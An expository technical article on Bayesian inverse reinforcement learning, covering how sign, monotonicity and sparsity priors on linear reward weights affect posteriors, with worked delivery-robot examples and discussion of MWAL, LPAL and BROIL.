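# Sign, monotonicity and sparsity priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

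## Reward weights, evidence and the place of the prior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. In IRL, an observer watches an agent, such as a driver or a pilot, and looks for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter flight, taxi route prediction and robots that steer around pedestrians among the uses of IRL.

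Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so reporting only one hides a good deal of uncertainty. Bayesian IRL represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over reward functions. As Ramachandran and Amir proposed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), it starts from an initial distribution (the prior), treats each observed action as evidence, and reports the updated distribution (the posterior). The prior also lets people include what they already know, which is often coarse. Someone may be sure that extra distance from pedestrians is never a drawback, or that most of what a sensor records is irrelevant, without being able to quantify either.

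### Features and weights

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it. In IRL the observer typically knows every part of the MDP except the reward function.

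Take a delivery robot that carries parcels through an office building. Its designers record its speed, its clearance from people, and the floor colour (1 on blue floor, 0 on grey). These are features: measurable properties on which the reward may depend. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features,

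R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

where φ is the list of feature values and each reward weight w says how much one unit of its feature is worth. The observer's task shrinks from finding a reward for every state to finding k numbers, three in the robot's case.

Linearity carries over from single steps to whole policies. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted sums of each feature when the agent follows it,

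μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and the value of the policy is then w·μ(π). For the robot, μ(π) holds three numbers: discounted totals of speed, of clearance and of time on blue floor. Two policies with the same three totals have the same value whatever the weights are. An observer can estimate μ for the demonstrator by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories.

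### Two models of choice

Evidence about w comes in two common forms, and each needs a model of how a person with weights w would behave. For demonstrations the usual choice is the Boltzmann model. Let Q⋆(s, a; w) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a; w)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, b; w)),

with the sum running over all actions b open to the person in s. The rationality parameter β > 0 sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

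The formula differs from the 2007 original in its normalisation. Ramachandran and Amir gave each action a probability proportional to exp(β Q⋆) but treated the denominator as a constant, although it changes with the reward. As a result, adding the same bonus to every state raises the apparent likelihood of the data without changing the behaviour. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called this choice ad hoc and normalised over the actions in each state. Recent work also normalises this way, including *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026).

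The other form of evidence is a pairwise choice: a person looks at two trajectories, ζ₁ and ζ₂, and says which is better. Write Δ for the discounted feature totals of ζ₁ minus those of ζ₂. The Bradley-Terry model gives

P(person prefers ζ₁ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·Δ)).

This is logistic regression without an intercept, with βw as the coefficients. Comparisons are much easier to compute with than demonstrations, because the demonstration model contains Q⋆ and so requires the observer to solve a planning problem for every candidate w.

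In both cases Bayes' rule combines the evidence D with the prior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

The full probability of a demonstration also includes the chances of the environment moving from state to state. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show that these terms cancel because they are the same for every reward.

### What no amount of data settles

Reward functions are hard to identify even with unlimited data. Arora and Doshi give the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir give a less degenerate example with four states. The expert keeps returning to a state s₁, from which its favoured action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The expert may return to s₁ because s₁ itself is valuable, or because it leads to s₂ or s₃ and one of those is valuable.

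Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for a given β, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result. Potential shaping adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where h is any function of the state. These additions telescope along a trajectory, leaving a shift that depends only on the starting state, so they don't affect the choice between actions. Redistribution moves reward among the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping its expected reward the same. It cannot occur when the reward depends only on the state and the action, as it does here.

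A linear reward with three weights leaves far less room for such disguises, but redundant features can reintroduce them. If the robot's designers had used two colour features, "blue" and "grey", exactly one of which equals 1 at every step, raising both weights by the same amount would add a constant to the reward at every step. This would not change behaviour in a task that cannot end early. A belief that blue floor is good would therefore be meaningless until the weight on grey was fixed. With a single 0/1 colour feature, the weight measures the reward for blue relative to grey, so its sign shows which colour is better.

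The scale of the weights is a separate difficulty, because behaviour identifies only the product βw. Multiplying w by a positive constant c multiplies every Q⋆ by c, and dividing β by c then restores the original choice probabilities. An observer who knows β can recover the scale from the person's mistakes. As Skalse and colleagues point out, noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones under this model, because the frequency of errors shows how large a difference in value is, whereas error-free answers give only a ranking. This depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. An observer who does not know β can fix it by convention or give it a prior, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did with a gamma distribution. With a prior on β, the data constrain the product and the priors determine how it is divided between β and w.

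Beliefs about sign and relevance do not have this problem. Since β is positive, βw and w have the same signs and the same zeros, so "clearance helps" and "floor colour is irrelevant" mean the same thing on any scale. The meaning of a belief about size, such as "the clearance weight is probably below 2", depends on β.

If the two trajectories in every comparison have equal discounted totals of some feature, its entry in Δ is always zero and its weight drops out of the likelihood. When the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, however many comparisons there are. Demonstrations are informative about a weight only if its feature varies among the courses of action open to the person. A courier who always keeps two metres from people in a busy corridor reveals something about clearance because she could have walked closer, but she reveals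 nothing about it in an empty building. Skalse and colleagues' theorems include a general form of this limit, in which rewards on transitions that nobody can reach may take any value.

### Acting on the posterior mean

Suppose the robot has to choose a policy while w is uncertain. If the true weights are w, the loss from following π is V⋆(w) − w·μ(π), where V⋆(w) is the best value any policy could achieve. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the least expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward.

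The proof starts from the fact that V⋆(w) does not depend on π, so minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected value. Value is linear in the weights, so E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π), and the policy that maximises this is, by definition, optimal for a reward with weights E[w]. (Ramachandran and Amir use a separate reward for each state, but value is linear in those rewards too.) The robot can therefore average thousands of candidate rewards and plan once, instead of searching for a compromise among them.

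The theorem as stated claims somewhat more than this, covering losses that collect the shortfall at every state into a vector and take its p-norm, for all p. The argument works at each state separately and for p = 1, where the norm is a plain sum, but the claim fails at p = 2. A counterexample has two equally likely reward functions, A and B, and two separate junctions where a robot turns left or right. Under A, turning left costs 0.9 at the north junction and 1 at the south, and turning right is free. Under B, turning right costs 1 at the north junction and 0.9 at the south, and turning left is free. The mean reward favours left at the north junction and right at the south, which gives a loss vector of length 0.9 under either reward function. Turning left at both junctions gives a length of about 1.35 under A and zero under B, for a lower average of 0.67. For a robot that starts from a known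 place, the natural measure is expected value from that start, and the theorem holds for that measure.

If a robot simply maximises expected value, the prior therefore affects its behaviour only through the posterior mean. Two posteriors with the same mean weights lead to the same policy, however much they differ in spread. If the posterior for the clearance weight is wide but symmetric about zero, the robot plans as though clearance did not matter.

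It may be reasonable to judge a robot's policy by more than its average return. Bajgar and colleagues compared two policies on 100 random gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. On their scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best achievable under the true reward. The policy for the posterior mean had an expected return of 112.1 under the posterior, against 107.7 for a risk-averse policy, which maximised the average over the worst tenth of cases. In that worst tenth, the risk-averse policy did better, scoring 62.1 against 59.9. Under the true reward the two were nearly equal, at 75.8 for the risk-averse policy and 75.4 for the other.

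*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) reports a different objection, that the mean reward can have an optimal policy that contradicts the expert's behaviour, because the average includes many rewards that do not fit the demonstrations. The proposed remedy is to use the single most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so averaging only those would keep that policy optimal. The conflict arises because the Boltzmann model leaves some probability on other rewards. The objection is correct, but the theorem is about expected loss, and keeping that low is a different aim from agreeing with the expert. Ramachandran and Amir add that posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, so the highest peak may represent the whole distribution badly.

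### An early test of domain knowledge

The 2007 paper already suggests choosing the prior to suit the problem. It proposes a uniform prior when the observer has no opinion about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range when only a few goal states matter.

Ramachandran and Amir then tried a more specific prior on adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in a single fact tend to have related rewards: once the agent is picking up the treasure chest, the lock on the door no longer matters. To express this they borrowed the Ising model from the physics of magnets,

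P(R) ∝ exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s) ),

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of states and the second over all states. J controls how neighbouring rewards go together; with the minus sign as written, a negative J favours neighbours of the same sign. H tilts every reward towards one sign, which makes it a crude ancestor of the sign beliefs at issue here.

They generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian ones. The rewards inferred under the Ising prior were closer to the true rewards. They call this result "significantly better" but present it as a chart, with no figures or statistical test in the text. They measured error in the reward and do not report whether the resulting policies also improved. They also chose the prior to suit a type of game they had built themselves. The results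 are fair evidence that the right kind of prior knowledge helps, but they give only a weak indication of how much.

A prior can also hurt performance. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran the 2007 method on random MDPs and mazes, it did worse than their own, and they suspected its "very restrictive prior" was the reason. Their method also used a different likelihood, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the prior.

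### The robot's evidence on clearance

Suppose people have compared a few routes for the delivery robot, with β fixed at 1 to set the scale of the weights. The log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its peak, so a normal curve approximates the likelihood well enough there. Suppose the curve for the clearance weight is centred at 0.2 with a standard error of 0.5, and that this evidence is separate from the evidence on speed and floor colour.

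Sixteen comparisons would produce about this much evidence. If each pair of routes differed only by one unit of clearance, and people chose the roomier route nine times out of sixteen, the estimated weight would be log(9/7) ≈ 0.25, with a standard error of 0.50. At a weight of 0.2, people pick the roomier route 55% of the time. One standard error above that, at 0.7, they pick it 67% of the time, and one below, at −0.3, they pick it 43% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with either a clear preference for the roomier route or a mild preference for the other one.

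Under a flat prior the posterior is the same normal curve. Its mean is 0.2, which is the weight the robot would plan with, and its central 95% interval runs from −0.78 to 1.18. About 34% of the probability lies below zero, where the weight would mean that people prefer the robot to pass closer to them. Few people who have met a delivery robot in a corridor would give that preference a probability close to 34%.

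## Known signs as hard constraints on the weights

A sign constraint gives zero prior probability to one sign of a weight. Someone who is certain that people do not want the robot to pass closer to them can use a sign constraint to exclude that preference.

### Orienting the features

Sign constraints are easier to handle if they all require the same sign. Designers can arrange this with oriented features, which are coded so that the designers believe more is better when the other features stay fixed. Clearance is already oriented, but for distance travelled they would record minus the distance. Reversing a feature's sign also reverses its weight's sign and leaves their product unchanged, so the set of possible rewards stays the same.

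Each known sign then becomes the constraint wⱼ ≥ 0. If the designers know all k signs, the allowed weights form the positive orthant, one of the 2ᵏ regions of weight space in which every weight has a fixed sign. If they don't know the sign of the weight on floor colour, they constrain only the other two weights.

Negating an unwanted feature, so that a collision is recorded as −1 and no collision as 0, avoids rewarding delay. Subtracting the feature from its maximum instead, so that a collision is 0 and no collision is 1, adds a constant to the reward at every step. In a delivery that ends on arrival, a robot with a positive weight on "no collision" would then collect more reward by taking longer.

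The signs alone are enough to rank some routes. If one route has at least as much of every oriented feature as another, then w·Δ ≥ 0 for every allowed w, and no comparison data can reverse the order. Ranking routes that trade one feature against another also requires evidence about the sizes of the weights.

### Cutting the posterior to the orthant

A sign constraint multiplies the prior by 1 inside the allowed region and by 0 outside it. The likelihood is unaffected, so the new posterior is the old one with the forbidden part removed and the rest scaled up to a total of one:

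p(w | D, w ≥ 0) = p(w | D) / P(w ≥ 0 | D) for w in the orthant, and 0 elsewhere.

This holds for any likelihood, including the Boltzmann model of demonstrations. It also suggests a simple way to compute the result, by drawing samples from the unconstrained posterior and discarding those with a forbidden sign. For the clearance weight, this keeps about 66% of the draws. With twenty independent weights whose estimates are all near zero, it would keep only about one in a million, so a sampler that stays inside the orthant is needed.

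When the likelihood is a normal curve with centre m and standard error s, and the prior is flat over positive values, the mean has a closed form. Let f and F be the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and let r = f(m/s)/F(m/s). Then

mean = m + s·r and standard deviation = s·√(1 − r(r + m/s)).

The robot's evidence has m = 0.2 and s = 0.5, so m/s = 0.4 and r = 0.368/0.655 = 0.562. The constraint raises the mean from 0.20 to 0.48 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.34. The central 95% interval becomes 0.02 to 1.27. Its upper end rises from 1.18 because the constraint spreads the probability that was below zero over the positive values.

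The most probable weight (the MAP estimate) is still 0.20, because the constraint removes only negative values. A robot that uses this estimate would plan as it did without the constraint, while one that uses the posterior mean would more than double its weight on clearance.

A constraint on one weight can also change the estimate of another. Suppose the roomier routes in the comparisons had also been slower, so that the errors in the estimated clearance and speed weights had a correlation of 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.5. If the constraint raised the mean clearance weight by 0.28, the mean speed weight would rise by 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17, even though the constraint applies only to clearance. This is because people who hesitate between a roomy slow route and a tight fast one must value speed more if they value clearance more.

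### Priors on a positive weight

Under a flat prior, a clearance weight of 100 is as plausible as a weight of 1. Four common alternatives allow only positive weights but make very large ones less likely. A half-normal prior is the right half of a normal curve centred at zero. An exponential prior has a density proportional to exp(−λw). A gamma prior has a density proportional to wᵃ⁻¹exp(−λw), which is the exponential when the shape a is 1. Under a log-normal prior, the logarithm of the weight has a normal distribution.

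In the table below, each of the four has a mean of 0.5, a weight at which people would pick the roomier route 62% of the time. The middle columns use the robot's evidence. The last column uses much stronger evidence, an estimate of 3.0 with the same standard error.

| Prior | Density near zero | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Posterior mean if the estimate were 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
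| Flat over positive values | level | 0.48 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Half-normal | at its highest, and nearly level | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| Exponential | at its highest, falling at once | 0.31 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | rises from zero | 0.38 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 1 on the log scale | vanishes | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2.7 |

With weak evidence, the four priors give similar estimates, all well below the flat prior's 0.48. They differ more when the evidence is strong. The half-normal shrinks an estimate by a fixed proportion, here 39%, so it suits a designer who is confident that no weight is far above the prior scale. The exponential subtracts a fixed amount, λs², here 0.5. The log-normal has the longest tail and barely moves a large estimate, so it is a reasonable choice when the size of a weight is uncertain by a factor of several.

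The prior's density near zero matters if the feature might be irrelevant. The log-normal and the gamma with shape 2 have zero density at a weight of zero, so using either one assumes that the feature matters at least a little. The half-normal and exponential do not require this assumption, and under the exponential the most probable clearance weight is exactly zero.

The length of a prior's tail can also affect a cautious planner. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used a gamma prior for the cost of leaving an ageing factory machine alone and a normal prior for the cost of replacing its parts. They had no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 reward functions from the priors. The policy for the mean reward never replaced anything, because the expected cost of neglect was low. A policy that maximised the average over the worst 1% of cases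 always replaced parts in the last of the machine's four states and sometimes in the second and third.

### Why poorly measured features gain weight

The correction s·r grows with the standard error, so a sign constraint adds the most to the weights with the least evidence. For example, suppose three oriented features have the same estimated weight of 0.2 but are backed by roughly 400, 16 and 4 comparisons, giving standard errors of about 0.1, 0.5 and 1. With a flat prior over positive values, their posterior means are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.88, so the feature with 4 comparisons gets about four times the weight of the one with 400.

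Such differences can change what the robot does. Suppose a detour adds one unit of clearance and loses 0.3 units of speed, and the speed weight is reliably estimated at 1. With a clearance weight of 0.20, the detour lowers the total reward by 0.10, so the robot stays on the direct route. With a weight of 0.48, the detour raises the reward by 0.18, so the robot takes it. In general, a planner with sign constraints gives up more of what people have clearly said they value in exchange for things they have only been assumed to like. For clearance, this error makes the robot more cautious and its deliveries slower.

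The calculation is correct for someone who believes the flat prior, but few people would. A proper prior limits the effect. Under the exponential prior with mean 0.5, the same three features get weights of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.40. If a feature never varied in the data, its weight has no finite mean under the flat prior and a mean of 0.5 under the exponential prior, a value set entirely by the designer.

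Irrelevant features make the problem worse, because their errors all go in the same direction. Suppose the designers include twenty features whose true weights are zero, each estimated with a standard error of 0.5. Without constraints, the estimates scatter on both sides of zero and partly cancel. With a flat prior over positive values, the posterior means are all positive and average about 0.45. A route with one more unit of each feature would then seem better by about 9 units of reward, when the true difference is zero. Designers who add many features because their signs are obvious therefore need a way to express that most of them may not matter.

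### Beating the expert with known signs

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) contains the clearest early use of known signs. It treats learning from an expert as a two-player game. Its algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), guards against the worst case and is not Bayesian, since it has no prior over the weights. It uses the demonstrations only as a standard to match or beat.

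In the game, the learner picks a policy π, which may be a random mixture of simpler policies. An imagined opponent picks the weights, which must be non-negative and add up to one, so as to make the learner look as bad as possible beside the expert. If μ_E holds the expert's feature expectations, the value of the game is

v⋆ = max over π of min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ].

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's margin over the expert is smallest. The learner therefore tries to maximize its smallest margin.

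The learner can always do at least as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game, v⋆, is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's, so v⋆ ≥ 0. The value is positive when some policy has more of every oriented feature than the expert's does, which makes it better than the expert's whatever the true weights are.

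Suppose a courier's route has discounted totals of 6 for speed and 4 for clearance. A route with totals of 7 and 5 beats hers by 1 for any weights that add up to one. A third route, with totals of 10 and 3, beats hers whenever the speed weight is above 0.2 but loses by 1 in the worst case. The 7-and-5 route is therefore the better choice in the game. A Bayesian who thought every split of the weights equally likely would prefer the third route, which beats the courier's by 1.5 on average.

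MWAL approximates the solution iteratively. It starts with equal weights, computes the best policy for them, and measures that policy's feature expectations. It then scales down each feature's weight, by more when the policy's margin over the expert on that feature is larger. After rescaling the weights to sum to one, it computes the next policy. The final policy picks one of the computed policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its value is at least the expert's plus v⋆, up to an error that shrinks with more rounds and more demonstrations.

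Abbeel and Ng's earlier method matches the expert's feature expectations instead, so its result is guaranteed to perform neither much better nor much worse than the expert. The number of rounds MWAL needs grows with log k, compared with k log k for feature matching in the original analysis. Which method needs fewer rounds also depends on the accuracy required. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) modifies Abbeel and Ng's algorithm so that the number of rounds needed for an error of ε grows only with log(1/ε), while methods like MWAL need on the order of 1/ε². Known signs do not reduce the number of demonstrations in MWAL's guarantee, and Syed and Schapire thought that their bound on demonstrations would apply to feature matching too.

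Without an expert, the learner can set μ_E to zero and maximise its smallest feature total. This is possible only because the signs are known. If the opponent could choose either sign, it could make any nonzero feature total count against the learner.

### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a simple driving simulator with random traffic on a three-lane highway. The simulator had three oriented features. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature was ½, ¾ or 1 for the three speeds. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another, deliberately bad, drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road.

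| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both experts' behavior, including their faults. MWAL did not imitate the bad expert at all, because careful driving at medium speed is better on every feature. With the fast expert, it kept the speed and collided at a rate of half a collision per second. Syed (2010) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that slowing down would have been a loss if the true reward depended only on speed, a possibility the worst-case criterion has to allow for.

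The theorem explains only some of these results. The fast expert was already at top speed, so no policy could have a positive margin on speed, and v⋆ was zero. An exact copy of the expert would therefore have satisfied the guarantee just as well as the policy that had half the collisions. Similarly, with no expert, careful driving has the same worst case at slow speed as at medium speed, because the smallest feature value is ½ in both, so something other than the worst case must have determined the choice between them.

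Syed's proposed explanation is that, under certain conditions, the algorithm behind MWAL goes on to improve the second-worst outcome once it can no longer improve the worst, then the third-worst, and so on. He found indirect support by comparing MWAL with LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), which solves the same game in a single linear programme. LPAL was faster in every gridworld he tried, taking 589 seconds against 1,874 on the largest. But when he trained both on three mediocre drivers and scored them on 10,000 random sets of positive weights, MWAL did better each time. With a fast driver as the demonstrator, for example, the average value was 9.83 for MWAL, 8.84 for LPAL and 8.25 for the driver. The two methods have the same guarantee, so the gap must come from how they choose among policies with the same worst case.

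The worst case also depends on the units of the features. If the collision and off-road features had run from 0 to 1, speed would have been the smallest feature, at ¾, for careful driving at medium speed. With no expert, the learner would then have gained by sometimes driving fast and accepting a few collisions. Syed gives a general example in which rescaling some rows of the game changes the best strategy. The dependence comes from requiring the weights to add up to one, since a sign constraint alone does not depend on units.

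### When a sign is uncertain

MWAL requires every weight to be nonnegative, so Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negation when the sign of its weight is uncertain. If floor colour appears as φ with weight a and as −φ with weight b, its net weight is a − b, which can be positive or negative.

Adding a negated copy of a feature forces the learner to match the expert on that feature. Because v⋆ is at least zero, the best policy's total for each listed feature is at least the expert's. This holds for both φ and −φ, so the policy and the expert must have equal totals of φ. If every feature has a negated copy, the method turns back into feature matching.

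Adding a negated copy of a single feature is enough to bring v⋆ down to zero, since the opponent can put all its weight on that feature and its copy. The learner may still do better than the expert on the other features, but the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. A Bayesian learner loses much less from one unknown sign. It can leave the floor-colour weight unconstrained and keep the benefit of the other signs, because it averages over the weights instead of optimising for the least favourable ones. In the Bayesian counterpart of the negated copy, the feature's weight is a − b, which has a Laplace prior if a and b have independent exponential priors with the same rate.

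### The objection from BROIL

Brown and colleagues make three criticisms of LPAL. First, it assumes positive weights, so someone has to know beforehand which features are good and which are bad. Second, it optimizes the policy for the reward under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator, even if the demonstrations contradict that reward. Third, it needs very accurate estimates of the expert's feature expectations, which require a large number of demonstrations.

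Their alternative, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), starts with samples from the posterior of Bayesian IRL. It then looks for the policy that maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance over the worst few per cent of the samples).

At λ = 1 this gives the optimal policy for the posterior mean, and at λ = 0 only the bad cases count. Performance can mean the policy's own return or its margin over the demonstrator. Either way, a reward that is very improbable given the demonstrations has little influence, because few samples resemble it.

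Brown and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid of white and red cells of unknown cost, using one demonstration that never visited the red cells. LPAL avoided the red cells, but attempting to match the demonstrator's feature totals made its policy highly random, and it did not always finish quickly. BROIL had better average and worst-case performance. This is weak evidence against using known signs. To avoid assuming any signs, Brown and colleagues rewrote LPAL to allow weights of either sign, which has the same effect as adding a negated copy of every feature, so the version they tested could only attempt to match the demonstrator. They also scored the methods on the same kind of posterior samples that BROIL is designed to optimise.

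The objection to worst cases is stronger than the objection to positive weights, and it also applies to MWAL. A driver who hits another car every second at top speed has given considerable evidence that she cares about speed and little about collisions, yet MWAL still treats a reward based entirely on collisions as possible. The objection to positive weights depends on whether the designers know the signs. If they do, they can use that knowledge in BROIL, which accepts any posterior, including one restricted to an orthant by a sign constraint.

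*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) drops the set of non-negative weights. It starts from a rough guess at the cost of every action in every state, and adds a penalty to the learner's objective equal to α times the squared distance from that guess. The larger α is, the more the result follows the guess rather than the demonstrations. The penalty has the same form as the logarithm of a normal prior centred on the guess, so unlike a hard constraint, it can represent doubt. But the method requires a number for each state and action, which is far more than a list of signs.

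### Known signs in recent reward design

Positive weights remain a convenient default. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that turns a written task description into a linear reward function. The last step finds the weights by asking a person to compare invented outcomes. At the start, each weight can be between 0 and 1. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin, and the procedure picks the next question so that its plane passes through the centre of the remaining region. For n features, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n times the logarithm of the required precision.

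Shi and Knox note that this starting region assumes oriented features, and recommend a range from −1 to 1 if negative weights are possible. With ten features, the positive region has about a thousandth of the volume of the wider one. The assumption can easily fail. Their list of measurements for a car journey contains trip duration, trip cost, peak acceleration and passenger satisfaction, and only passenger satisfaction is better when it is larger. A designer who used the other three with the positive region, without reversing their signs, would exclude the correct weights before asking the first question.

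The procedure keeps a region of acceptable weights rather than a posterior. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since each question divides weights that are all still possible. But the answers can still be wrong, and the procedure has no rationality parameter to allow for mistakes. If the person misreads one comparison, the procedure excludes the true weights, and no later answer can restore them. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen with real people. A Bayesian version with the same positive starting region would keep the sign constraint absolute but treat each answer as uncertain evidence, so later answers could outweigh a mistaken one.

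## Soft sign beliefs and monotone rewards that are not linear

A designer who is 90% sure that people prefer more clearance would overstate that belief by imposing a sign constraint. A soft sign prior favours the expected sign but leaves the other one possible. The designer may also doubt that the reward is linear. The first half-metre of clearance might matter a great deal and the fifth metre not at all, which a single weight cannot describe.

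### Updating a soft sign prior

Take a density g over positive sizes, such as a half-normal or an exponential, and let p be the probability of the expected sign. The prior density at w is then

p·g(w) for w > 0, and (1 − p)·g(−w) for w < 0.

At p = ½ this prior is symmetric about zero, and at p = 1 it is a hard constraint. To update it, multiply by the likelihood L(w) and add up each side. The positive side comes to p·A, where A is the integral of L(w)g(w) over positive w. The negative side comes to (1 − p)·B, where B is the integral of L(−w)g(w) over the same range. The posterior odds on the sign are therefore

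P(w > 0 | D) / P(w < 0 | D) = [p / (1 − p)] × [A / B].

When p = ½ the first factor equals 1, so A/B is the posterior odds under a symmetric prior. For other values of p, the posterior odds are A/B times the prior odds.

For the delivery robot, the flat prior gave a probability of 0.655 that the clearance weight is positive, or odds of 1.90. A prior probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. Multiplying the two odds gives 17.1, or a probability of 0.945. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the means on the positive and negative sides, 0.48 and −0.33.

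| Prior probability of a positive weight | Posterior probability | Posterior mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.816 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 |

Setting p = 0.9 gives most of the effect of the hard constraint. The detour described earlier, which gains one unit of clearance but loses 0.3 units of speed, becomes worthwhile once the clearance weight exceeds 0.30, and p ≈ 0.65 is enough for that. Keeping some doubt about the sign therefore loses little here, and it allows data to correct a wrong belief. At p = 0.9, data that favour a negative weight by 9 to 1 bring the odds back to even, whereas no data can do so at p = 1.

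The choice of g matters less than p in this example. Replacing the flat halves with half-normals of mean 0.5 changes the posterior probability from 0.945 to 0.937. But the rule needs the same g on both sides, so a designer who thinks any negative weight must be small has to compute A and B with different densities.

With several features, the easiest method is to draw samples of w under the symmetric prior and then reweight them. Each sample is multiplied by a factor of pⱼ for every weight with the expected sign and 1 − pⱼ for every weight without it. This treats the sign beliefs as independent. If a designer holds twenty independent sign beliefs at 90% each, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%, so rounding them all up to certainty would probably exclude the true weights.

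A normal prior with a positive mean also favours one sign. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a normal prior, taking the means from demonstrations for the features a person taught well and setting the rest to zero. But a normal prior combines a belief about sign with a belief about size. One with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.39 puts 90% of its probability on positive weights. Updating on the robot's estimate of 0.2 lowers that probability to 89.6%, even though the estimate is positive, because 0.2 is below the prior mean. That update is correct for someone who expected a weight near 0.5, but not for someone who only had a view about the sign.

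### Three meanings of "more is better"

"More clearance is better" can mean that clearance has a positive weight in a linear reward, so each extra metre adds the same amount. It can also mean that the reward is monotone in clearance, so it never falls as clearance increases with the other features fixed. A positive weight is the special case in which the reward rises in a straight line.

Neither claim about the reward implies that someone who values clearance will keep plenty of it, though people also use the phrase to make that prediction. Suppose a courier's reward is 2 × speed + 1 × clearance. One route has totals of 7 for speed and 4 for clearance, and another has 5 and 6. She takes the first because its reward is 18 and the second's is 16, so she ends up with less clearance. If she faced the same choice every day, an observer who left speed out of the model would conclude that she dislikes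 clearance.

A weaker prediction holds for someone who plans perfectly. If the clearance weight rises by d and the other weights stay fixed, the best policy never has less clearance than before. Let π be optimal for the old weights w and π′ for the new ones, and write μ_c for a policy's total clearance. Then w·μ(π) ≥ w·μ(π′), and w·μ(π′) + dμ_c(π′) ≥ w·μ(π) + dμ_c(π). Adding the inequalities and dividing by d gives μ_c(π′) ≥ μ_c(π). A positive weight therefore means the courier keeps at least as much clearance as she would if indifferent to it, which may still be very little.

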